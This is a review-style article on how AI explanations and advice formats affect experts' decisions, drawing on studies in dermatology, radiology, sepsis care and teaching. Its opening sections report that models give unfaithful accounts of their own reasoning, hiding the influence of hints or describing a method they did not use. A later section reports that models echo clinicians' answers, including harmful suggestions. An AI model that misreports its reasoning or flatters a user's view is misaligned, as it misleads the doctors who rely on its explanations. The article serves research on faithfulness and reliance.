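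A model's account of how it reached an answer is sometimes false. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, added 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined a rough estimate of the sum with more exact calculation. When asked about its method, it described the school method of adding digits and carrying the one. Readers couldn't have detected the mismatch from the text, because the school method is correct and gives the same answer.

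Researchers who can't look inside a model often test its reasoning by adding a hint to a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available models and found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 40% to 90% of such cases, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87% of the models' preliminary reasoning but only 29% of their answer texts, so a doctor who reads only the answer would miss most of the acknowledgements.

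Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 medical questions to GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. When a hint named a wrong option, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. A doctor who types in her suspected diagnosis gives the model a similar hint, and an explanation that cites only the patient's symptoms would hide the influence of her suggestion.

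Another test is to remove a fact the model cited and ask the question again. In Afolabi and colleagues' study, this changed the answer only about 10% of the time. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) found that it did so 23% of the time with six other models. In one of their cases, GPT-4o-mini cited a newborn's facial abnormalities and heart defect. Removing the heart defect changed its answer, but removing the facial abnormalities did not.

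The removal test can make reasoning look less faithful than it is. Suppose a patient has four signs of melanoma and any three would be enough for the diagnosis. A dermatologist who used all four would keep her diagnosis if any one were missing, so the test would wrongly suggest that she used none of them. Bolla and colleagues found that cited facts made a difference less often when the answer was right (21%) than when it was wrong (40%). They suspect that models reach right answers by shortcuts, but right answers may instead come more often from cases with more evidence than the answer requires.

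In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) also object to the hint test. Any short account of a vast calculation leaves things out, so an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. In their experiments, mostly on small models, many of these explanations passed other tests of faithfulness. With 16 attempts per question, one model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning a professor's suggestion at least once, but extra attempts hardly helped with hints hidden in the formatting. Their objection is fair, and it rules out dismissing all written reasoning as invention. But a doctor usually reads one explanation, and it may omit the influence she most needed to know about.

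How closely a model's written reasoning follows its computation also depends on the question. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained small programs to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. On questions that mainly required recall, the programs could often predict the answer near the start of the reasoning, long before the text indicated a conclusion. On hard science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text and internal activity moved towards the answer at about the same rate, though the match was looser for GPT-OSS. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, also found that models often settle on an answer in a single step and then write more steps that don't affect it.

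Boppana and colleagues found that the model backtracked or reconsidered in its text almost only in responses where the internal prediction also shifted a lot. An expert can therefore take visible hesitation as a likely sign of real uncertainty. A long, orderly argument is weaker evidence of careful work, because the model may have settled on its answer before writing most of it.

An unfaithful rationale can still help an expert who checks its steps. If a model says that a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm has a perimeter of 30 cm, an engineer can confirm that 5² + 12² = 13² and that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. The answer is right whether the model followed those steps or recalled it from training. In medicine, checking the steps seldom proves the answer. A dermatologist can confirm that a lesion has grown since March and that melanomas grow, but the lesion may still be harmless.

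She also can't conclude from sound steps that the model reached its answer by them. If it responded to the ruler instead, its answer for the next patient may be wrong but come with an equally good rationale. Checking the rationale gives her evidence about this answer, but she needs test results to judge how the model will do on other patients.

### The case against explanation

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field should stop trying to build users' trust by explaining opaque models after the fact. Such an explanation is a second, simpler account of the model. If it matched the model completely, people could understand the model directly and wouldn't need the explanation. Otherwise, it is unfaithful, or nobody knows how faithful it is, and the user has to judge the explanation as well as the answer. The studies of written reasoning strengthen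 this case by showing that a model can give plausible reasons for an answer that came from a hint.

Afroogh and colleagues propose that qualified experts instead test a model's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes. Doctors already judge some drugs this way, prescribing them because trials show that they work, even if nobody fully understands how.

The argument's weak point is that an account can omit most of a model and still be accurate about the part that matters. For example, the statement "The output falls from 70% to 15% when the ruler is cropped out" doesn't reproduce the model, but anyone with access to the tool can confirm it, and the dermatologist learns from it that she should discount the warning. Barez and colleagues set a similar standard, under which a faithful explanation only has to cover the causally important factors.

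Explanations can also sometimes fill gaps that testing leaves. An accuracy figure doesn't show which answers are wrong, and tests can miss a fault like reliance on the ruler if the test photographs contain rulers too. Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation methods help developers with debugging.

Their case is therefore strong against explanations that invite trust without giving the expert anything to check, but much weaker against a path through a maze or a claim about the ruler that she can test. It also has little bearing on the auditor, who needs a record of the decision whether or not anyone trusts the model. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues ask researchers to define an explanation's purpose before testing whether it works. In their small study, explanations made clinicians more confident but not significantly more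 accurate, which is a poor result if the purpose was to improve their decisions.

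## Experiments on explanations with experts and lay users

Researchers can test an explanation by giving people the same advice with and without it and comparing their decisions. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; results in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) reports such an experiment on skin disease, with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Each participant judged 12 photographs with and without an AI's diagnosis, which came in one of four displays. The basic display gave only the diagnosis and the model's confidence in it. The others offered a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short written rationale.

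GPT-4V wrote the rationales, but a separate image model made the diagnoses. The researchers gave GPT-4V each photograph with its diagnosis and told it to give the reasons for that diagnosis. GPT-4V therefore produced reasons for wrong diagnoses as well as right ones, and those reasons couldn't show what the image model had based its diagnoses on.

### Stronger effects in both directions

The lay people had to decide whether each photograph showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on 10 of each person's 12 images. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with the AI's help.

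| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with the basic display, a rationale added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost another 6.5 when it was wrong. Its average effect therefore depends on how often the AI is right:

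average effect = accuracy × extra gain − (1 − accuracy) × extra loss

At the experiment's AI accuracy of 83%, the net effect of rationales is 0.83 × 4.8 − 0.17 × 6.5, or about +2.9 points. If the gain when the AI is right and the loss when it is wrong stayed the same, rationales would stop helping once the AI's accuracy fell to 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5), or about 58%.

The rationales raised average accuracy because they made lay people follow the AI more, and the AI was better at the task than they were. The rationales did not make people better at telling right advice from wrong. Across all four displays, lay accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, but anyone who had accepted every answer would have scored 83.3%.

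Lay people also seemed not to notice when a rationale was poor. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation was rated low, rationales raised lay accuracy by 11.7 points more than heat maps did. The rationales rarely invented features, but they often cited ambiguous ones. In one case, the image model misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's rationale cited the different shapes of the mole's two halves. A lay person who had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign had little reason to doubt that rationale.

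Medical students showed the same pattern. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 257 students at a Chinese teaching hospital to choose the right medicine for 15 patients. The students divided 100 points among five options, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. About half of them also saw the model's reasons. Seeing the reasons raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the recommendation was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong. GPT-4o was right 73% of the time, so the average gain was 3.3 points. With effects of this size, showing reasons improves average accuracy only if the model is right more than 44% of the time.

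Showing the model's uncertainty did not reduce the harm from explaining wrong recommendations. When the recommendation was wrong, explanations lowered students' scores by 3.1 points if the display named one medicine, but by 6.6 if it gave two with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a convincing explanation makes students too certain despite the stated doubt. Explanations did the most harm to the more capable students who had been suitably unsure of their own answers. These students gained only 3.6 points from explanations, but lost 12.4 when the AI was wrong.

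Khanna and colleagues propose showing reasons only when the model is highly confident. They estimate that this would achieve more than always showing them, but it would work only if the model's confidence distinguished well between its correct and incorrect answers.

### Doctors in the dermatology experiment

The physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment had a much harder task than the lay people. They had to name up to three possible diseases from a photograph, without the patient's history or an examination. Most of the images showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a lymphoma of the skin. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time.

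The basic display raised this by 25.8 points and the rationales by 17.7. The 8.1-point difference, an apparent reversal of the lay result, was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with rationales doing anything from 21 points worse to 4 points better than the basic display, so they don't establish that rationales help doctors less.

Wrong AI advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's explanation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and can check the AI's advice against it.

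A simpler explanation is that a group that is right 11.5% of the time can't lose 21 points. If a physician thought a rash was eczema, saw the AI's wrong diagnosis of Lyme disease and switched to it, she relied on bad advice, but her accuracy didn't fall because her first answer was also wrong. Most of the physicians did have a diagnosis in mind, but it was usually wrong. To find out whether they resisted the AI's errors, the researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted its wrong diagnoses.

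The finding that medical students deferred more than physicians comes from 320 students who did the same task. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. This measure mixes deference with lack of skill, because someone who ignored the AI but got the cases with wrong advice wrong anyway would also count as deferential. Each participant saw only two or three such cases. The same flaw makes it hard to interpret the finding that deferential people did worse without AI.

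The physicians also missed a lot of good advice. The AI was right on about 80% of the cases, but the physicians' first choice with AI was right only about 33% of the time. When the AI was right, their first choice matched its answer at most 41% of the time, and that assumes they got every case with wrong advice wrong. Their three choices included the right disease about 60% of the time, so they sometimes listed the AI's answer second or third. The researchers had picked images on which the model did better than usual. The real model averaged only 48% accuracy across the four main diseases, so some doubt would have been sensible with it.

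Rationales more clearly helped physicians match their confidence to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with a rationale and 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong can order a biopsy or refer the patient, even if the rationale hasn't given her the diagnosis.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. Some gave their own answer first. The others saw the AI's answer at the start and then reconsidered their decision with it hidden. The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy. The gap was half a point for lay people and two points for physicians, and chance could easily explain both.

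Showing the AI's answer first may have affected deference. It raised the share of deferential lay people by 8.4 percentage points on average, though this was not significant after statistical adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who saw rationales. With 153 physicians in eight groups, or about 19 per group, that is a difference of three or four people. Columbia University quotes Xu as saying that rationales shown first produced particularly strong deference even in physicians. Xu and colleagues call the result clear evidence for having clinicians answer first, but it is better seen as a reason to test the question with more doctors.

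### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Written reasoning looks much more useful in an experiment on radiologists that appeared in April 2026. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Every case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output as a brief answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The brief answers averaged 63 words and sometimes included a reason, so they were not always predictions alone.

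| | Brief answer | Ranked list | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's diagnosis right | 75% | 65% (first on list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Right advice followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong advice followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two rows depend on whether the explanation was correct. Of the three gains, only the 12.2-point gain for step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The step-by-step group also beat the brief-answer group by 7.2 points, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 14.2.

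Some of this advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step, but only 15 when it answered briefly. If radiologists accept correct advice about 90% of the time, one more correct answer in 20 raises their score by up to 4.5 points, more than half of the 7.2-point advantage.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways and got conflicting results. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, the step-by-step group still did best. They also ran a comparison using only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, apparently eight of the 20. In those cases, accuracy was 90% with brief answers, 94% with step-by-step reasoning and 96% with ranked lists, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. GPT-4 must have been right on nearly all of these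 cases for accuracy to be so high, so the second comparison can't show whether reasoning helps radiologists catch errors.

The researchers believe that it does, and that this explains much of the gain. The figures support this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the ranked lists. Radiologists overrode wrong advice about 70% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, and 69% to 75% of the time with brief answers. The reasoning seems to have helped mostly by making them more willing to accept correct diagnoses, particularly when the explanation contained mistakes. In those cases, they accepted 94% of correct diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and 81% with brief answers.

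The ranked lists did badly although they resemble ordinary medical practice. When the first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists overrode it only 20% to 37% of the time, even though the right one was second on the list in three of the seven cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop thinking of other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete, but this can't fully explain the errors in cases where the right diagnosis was on the list. GPT-4 also failed on different cases in different formats, so some of the lists' errors may have been harder to recognise.

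GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists. The best format brought the radiologists closer to the model's accuracy but not above it, and the rationales had a similar effect on lay people judging moles.

### True statements that support a wrong answer

An explanation can be accurate even when the diagnosis is wrong. If a model wrongly reports pneumonia and points to a shadow at the base of the left lung, the shadow may really be there. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had three radiologists rate the accuracy of explanations separately from the advice, and sorted the cases into four kinds.

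| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation more accurate | Convincing | Misleading |
| Explanation less accurate | Confusing | Revealing |

They then tested 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The AI suggested one finding per X-ray and was right 70% of the time.

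Across all cases, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, participants with only a written explanation scored 6.2 points lower than those with a heat map and 7.3 points lower than those with both. Results were worst when a wrong finding came with a fairly accurate text. Participants were about 10% more likely to agree with it than with a wrong finding that had no explanation.

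Adding a heat map to the text helped in the convincing and revealing cases, where accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. A doctor might read that the lower left lung looks cloudy, see that the heat map highlights the heart, and become suspicious. But she can't know beforehand which kind of case she has, and there was no benefit on average across all four kinds.

The participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. On average, they ranked written explanations best and heat maps worst, below no explanation. They also thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the same image model made all the predictions. Participants spent 43 seconds on an X-ray with a written explanation and 36 seconds without any explanation.

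### Who benefits

Specialists may gain little from an explanation that helps other doctors. Nicolson and colleagues cite an X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2023) that compared radiologists with doctors in internal and emergency medicine. Some of the advice came with marks on the image showing where the abnormality was. The marks made the other doctors more accurate but had no significant effect on radiologists, who could usually find the abnormality themselves. On one difficult case, the marks seemed to help radiologists too. All the advice was correct, so the experiment could not measure the harm explanations do when the AI is wrong.

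Clinicians in the same job can also respond very differently. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. Their average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 with a model's estimates, and 14.3 when they also saw parts of earlier images that the model had treated as similar. The last improvement could easily be due to chance. The explanations always came in the third round, so practice could also have contributed.

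Some participants' errors changed much more than this small average change. When explanations were added, two participants' errors fell by 7.1 days, while another's rose by 4.6 days. One of the two who improved most said that seeing where the model looked had increased her trust and understanding. A participant who got worse said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Another felt that proof of the model's accuracy was all the explanation she needed. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit.

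Participants who called the explanations helpful tended to improve, unlike in Kayser and colleagues' study, where people preferred the text that misled them. The study had only ten participants, so this is weak evidence that clinicians can judge what helps them. None was an expert at the exact task either, because sonographers normally work out fetal age from measurements.

Explanations can also change experts' attitudes more than their decisions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that dermatologists trusted an AI more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it explained its answers. According to Xu and colleagues, the same experiment found no significant improvement in accuracy over AI advice without explanations.

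### The average effect

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 papers. People with an AI and an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people who had the AI's answer alone, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.16. With a difference that small, a randomly chosen person with explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person with only the AI's answer about 52 or 53 times in 100.

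Even this estimate may be too high. The advantage of explanations over plain AI advice was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, in those with a low risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

The analysis has two limitations for experts using language models. It covered explanations that show influential features, similar examples, or changes that would alter the answer, so it doesn't establish how well fluent written rationales work. It also averaged results across right and wrong advice, so a small average gain like this one could come from explanations that made people follow the AI more in every case or from explanations that had almost no effect.

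### Why the results differ

The model's accuracy explains much of these results. If an explanation makes people accept more advice, whether right or wrong, it will help on average when the model is usually right and more accurate than they are. This fits the results for lay people and medical students. It also suggests that explanations from current models, which are right more often than GPT-4 was, would appear more helpful on average. But that would show only that people had accepted more answers, which they could have done without an explanation. Experts would still need a way to catch the remaining errors.

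Task knowledge matters too, because a person with no evidence of her own has only the explanation to go on. That would explain why the marks helped emergency doctors but not radiologists. Explanations can help experienced doctors too. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists averaged more than 13 years of medical experience and gained from step-by-step reasoning, but their cases came from a diagnostic challenge in a medical journal, and several would have been unfamiliar to many of them. As with seniority, the benefit seems to depend on how well someone can judge the particular case.

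The explanations also differed in content. The skin rationales were short lists of features, which GPT-4V wrote to support a diagnosis it had not made. The explanations shown to radiologists averaged 189 words and connected the patient's history, symptoms and scans to a diagnosis that the same model had made. Both kinds give a doctor reasons to believe the answer, but a longer argument may also give her facts she had overlooked, which could help her even if she distrusts the conclusion.

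The last difference is whether the reader can check the reasons given, which Fok and Weld consider essential. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of puzzle with participants who were not domain experts. In the visual puzzles, people had to find the missing panel in a pattern, and those who saw the AI's answer gained nothing further from its written explanation. In a separate test, 27 people saw the answer first and then the explanation. Their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8% after they read the explanation, while their confidence rose.

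The second kind came from a law school admission test, where the reader can check each step of an argument against the text of the question. Explanations from ChatGPT-5 raised people's accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%. People who saw the explanations agreed with 89% of the AI's right answers, compared with 63% for people who saw only the answer. They also corrected more of its wrong answers, 48% compared with 28%. The explanations therefore did more than increase deference, which would have raised agreement with right answers but reduced corrections of wrong ones.

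This is the best evidence here that a written explanation can help people tell right advice from wrong, but each group had only 20 people. The experiment with visual puzzles also used an older language model, so better writing might account for some of the difference. Explanations by human experts, which readers could also compare with the question, raised accuracy only to 55.5%. Explanations probably need to be easy to follow as well as possible to check. Comparable experiments with practising lawyers or engineers are hard to find.

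Whether people can check the facts behind a rationale could also explain why rationales about moles mislead lay people, who can confirm that a border is irregular but not what that means. The radiologists could confirm that a patient had long been blind in one eye and had liver masses, and they knew what those facts suggest together. Yet they followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with brief answers, so being able to check the facts did not noticeably help them catch errors.

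These explanations for the differences remain guesses, because the experiments varied in several ways at once. A hospital could test the last explanation by showing radiologists the same answers from the same model with no reasons, with reasons that only describe the bright spot, or with reasons they can check, such as the spot's measured density and its size on last year's scan. It would then count separately how often they accepted right and wrong answers. If the checkable reasons raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, they would be helping radiologists judge the advice. If acceptance of both rose, the reasons would only be making the model more persuasive.

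## The form and timing of advice

The same answer can influence an expert differently depending on how and when the tool presents it. A tool could label the bright spot on the radiologist's scan "bleed" as soon as she opens it, offer her two or three possible diagnoses, or wait until she has recorded her own reading. The table lists the main design choices and how each might affect experts' reliance on the tool.

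| Choice | How it might help | How it might backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Several options instead of one recommendation | The expert has to choose, so she has to think | Comparing options takes attention away from the case |
| Options to avoid | She reconsiders a risky plan but still finds the answer herself | A wrong warning puts her off a good plan |
| Advice after her own answer | She has a reading of her own to compare with the advice | She clings to her first answer, and each case takes longer |
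| Advice only on request | She is less likely to resist advice that she asked for | She doesn't ask when she needs it |
| Separate findings instead of one merged verdict | A conflict between the findings warns her of an error | She mistakes agreement for independent confirmation |

### One recommendation or several options

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors raise the patient's blood pressure with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but often disagree about how much of each to give. Sivaraman and colleagues studied a model that advises on this choice for the next four hours of treatment. It finds the 100 most similar past cases, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. The twelve possible treatments combine four ways of managing fluids with three levels of vasopressors.

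The researchers first estimated how 6,928 past patients would have fared if their doctors had followed the model. On a score that mainly added 15 points for survival and subtracted 15 for death, the model's recommendations did about 3 points better than the doctors' actual decisions. This advantage shrank significantly in two groups of complex cases: patients with abnormal results in at least five of eight body systems, and patients for whom the plausible treatments differed widely. The doctors' decisions had higher estimated scores in these groups, by 3.0 and 1.4 points respectively, though either lead could be due to chance.

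In the second part, 228 US critical care physicians each decided four to six complex cases, choosing from 14 to 16 treatments, and saw the model's advice on all but one case. One group saw a single recommended treatment. Another saw two or three options to consider, which had the lowest predicted risk of death. A third saw one to three options to avoid, which had the highest predicted risk. Five sepsis specialists had rated every treatment beforehand, and a decision counted as optimal if no other treatment for that patient had a higher rating.

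| Advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Among the four rates of optimal decisions, the only significant difference was between one recommendation and options to avoid. The recommendation's lead of 9 points over no advice narrowly missed significance (p = 0.077), and its lead over options to consider was further from significance (p = 0.14). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a recommendation is better than no advice. But physicians who saw a recommendation made optimal decisions far more often than they would have by always following it.

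The researchers had expected the less prescriptive displays to protect physicians' judgement. They suggest that a single recommendation takes little effort to understand, which leaves physicians more attention for the patient. Seven physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the case, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. One who saw several options found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". This explanation is tentative, because these are only a few comments and the three groups rated their displays about equally usable. The result doesn't count against Miller's proposal to give evidence for and against each diagnosis, because the physicians who saw options got no such evidence.

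### Adapting weak advice

Physicians who saw a poor recommendation could follow part of it and change the rest. For example, if the model recommended up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, a physician might give the fluid but add one vasopressor. Sivaraman and colleagues call such a plan adjacent, because it matches the recommendation on one treatment and is one step away on the other.

Physicians chose exactly the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, which suggests some over-reliance. Physicians were more selective about choosing plans adjacent to the recommended one. The share of adjacent plans fell from 48.7% without advice to 21.3% with it when the recommendation was good, and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor. The rise was not significant on its own, but the difference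 between the two changes was. When the advice was poor, adjacent plans were optimal much more often than plans further away.

One case involved a woman with very low blood pressure from a kidney infection. Physicians who saw the model's recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely than unaided physicians to make a vasopressor conditional on her response to fluid. The model could not have recommended this, because none of the twelve treatments it could recommend was conditional.

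If a log recorded only whether an expert followed the advice, 73% of these decisions would count as rejections, and a physician who improved a recommendation would look the same as one who ignored it. Relative AI reliance also misses some improvements, because it counts an answer only if the expert corrects it fully. Weight of advice can measure partial movement toward the advice, but only for numerical answers and only if the expert's first answer was recorded.

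The evidence for adaptation is indirect. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and they did not ask physicians for a plan before showing them the advice. A third of the decisions made without advice were also adjacent to what the model would have recommended, so an adjacent plan doesn't prove that a physician adapted the advice. The recommendation also appears to have been good in only two of the six cases. Adaptation is still the most natural explanation for why physicians moved towards adjacent plans mainly when the recommendation was weak.

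### Answering before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person think the case through. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve this purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI that identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some had to answer before seeing the advice, some saw it only if they clicked a button, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. The table compares the pooled results for these three designs with those for ordinary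 designs that showed the advice and an explanation immediately.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced over-reliance but barely changed overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the meals where the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain on the meals where it was wrong. Even with the forcing steps, people did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI.

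Participants rated the tools with forcing steps as more complex than the other tools (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. On the full task, which included choosing the best substitute, the steps clearly helped people deal with wrong advice only if they enjoyed effortful thinking. Designers who test a tool by asking users which version they prefer may therefore reject the one that best protects users from errors.

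Trainee teachers are closer to experts. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave them 12 classroom scenarios and asked them to choose a teaching plan and the reason for it. In one scenario, a student rarely speaks in class but takes notes and completes the work. The misleading advice was that the student's silence showed a lack of engagement. One group of trainees answered before seeing the advice, and another saw the advice first.

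| | Answered first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when advice was misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct when advice was good | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the advice was misleading, trainees who answered before seeing it did about as well as a third group that had no AI, while those who saw the advice first did worse than that group. When the advice was good, answering first did not detectably hurt performance, but it could have lowered it by roughly 12 points. Half of the advice was misleading, far more than a good tool would give, so the average benefit in this experiment is larger than a school could expect.

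Seeing an AI's answer before giving one's own may be better when the model is usually right. *From Tool to Teammate* compared the two orders among 70 physicians using a version of GPT-4 that outscored them. Those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, and those who answered first averaged 82%, a difference that chance could explain. But the AI-first group scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. It also took 631 seconds per case, compared with 723 for the answer-first group once the researchers excluded physicians who had not followed the instructions. Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiment found no detectable effect of order on accuracy.

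For open-ended work, the best time to consult AI may depend on the deadline. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to imagine that they were city councillors deciding whether to drop lawsuits against a company that had polluted the water, in return for its help with the clean-up. Participants had to justify their decision using seven documents, some of them biased or irrelevant. They had 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot in the first third of that time, in the last third, throughout, or never.

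With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays, averaging 3.8 points compared with 2.75 for those who never had it. With 30 minutes, people who had started on their own tended to write better essays. Those who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. Late access also led to less one-sided essays than no access. No lawyers took part, but a lawyer with an afternoon to write a memo has a similar reason to read the documents before asking a model about them. If she has only 10 minutes before a hearing, she may do better to ask at once.

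### When the model sees the expert's answer

Asking experts to answer before they see the model's advice can backfire if the model sees their answers, because it may repeat them. In *From Tool to Teammate*, physicians in the answer-first group pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but its diagnoses still included all three of the physician's in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen the physician's answers.

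Lopez and colleagues tested how seeing an expert's reasoning changed models' diagnoses, using 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight models. When the models saw an expert's reasoning, they included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, partly because they could copy it from the expert's list. When they saw reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis, they included it 5.4 points less often on average. The loss was almost 30 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Models also repeated harmful suggestions. GPT-4o repeated 90% of those that could have caused severe harm, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 31%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered the lost accuracy in all three models tested this way.

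A designer can avoid most of this problem by having the model analyse the case before it receives the expert's answer. The tool can store both answers and then show the expert where they differ. Instructing the model to ignore an answer it has already received is much less reliable.

### Advice on request or only when reliable

Showing advice only on request may suit experts who resent interruptions. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people resist unsolicited advice when it contradicts their first idea. In their experiment, a button that revealed the advice worked about as well as the other two forcing steps. But the expert has to notice when she needs help, and a radiologist who has confidently mistaken a bleed for calcium has no reason to request advice.

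A tool can also withhold predictions that are unreliable. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with US clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure. One group saw all of an AI's predictions. For the other, the tool withheld unreliable predictions, and clinicians had to confirm that they should make the assessment on their own. Withholding predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, in which clinicians miss a condition that is present. Some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. If so, the tool should state that it has no reliable answer about the condition.

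### One verdict or separate findings

Many models combine several kinds of data. A tool for brain scans might base one verdict on both the image and the patient's blood tests. Showing a separate verdict for each source could reveal a conflict that the combined verdict does not show. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this idea with 240 people who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each person judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. Everyone saw an overall verdict from GPT-5.1, and half also saw one verdict based only on the photographs and another based only on the specifications.

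The overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed. Showing people the separate verdicts changed their decisions only when the two verdicts agreed.

| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts too |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agreed: followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agreed: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts disagreed: followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
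| Verdicts disagreed: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

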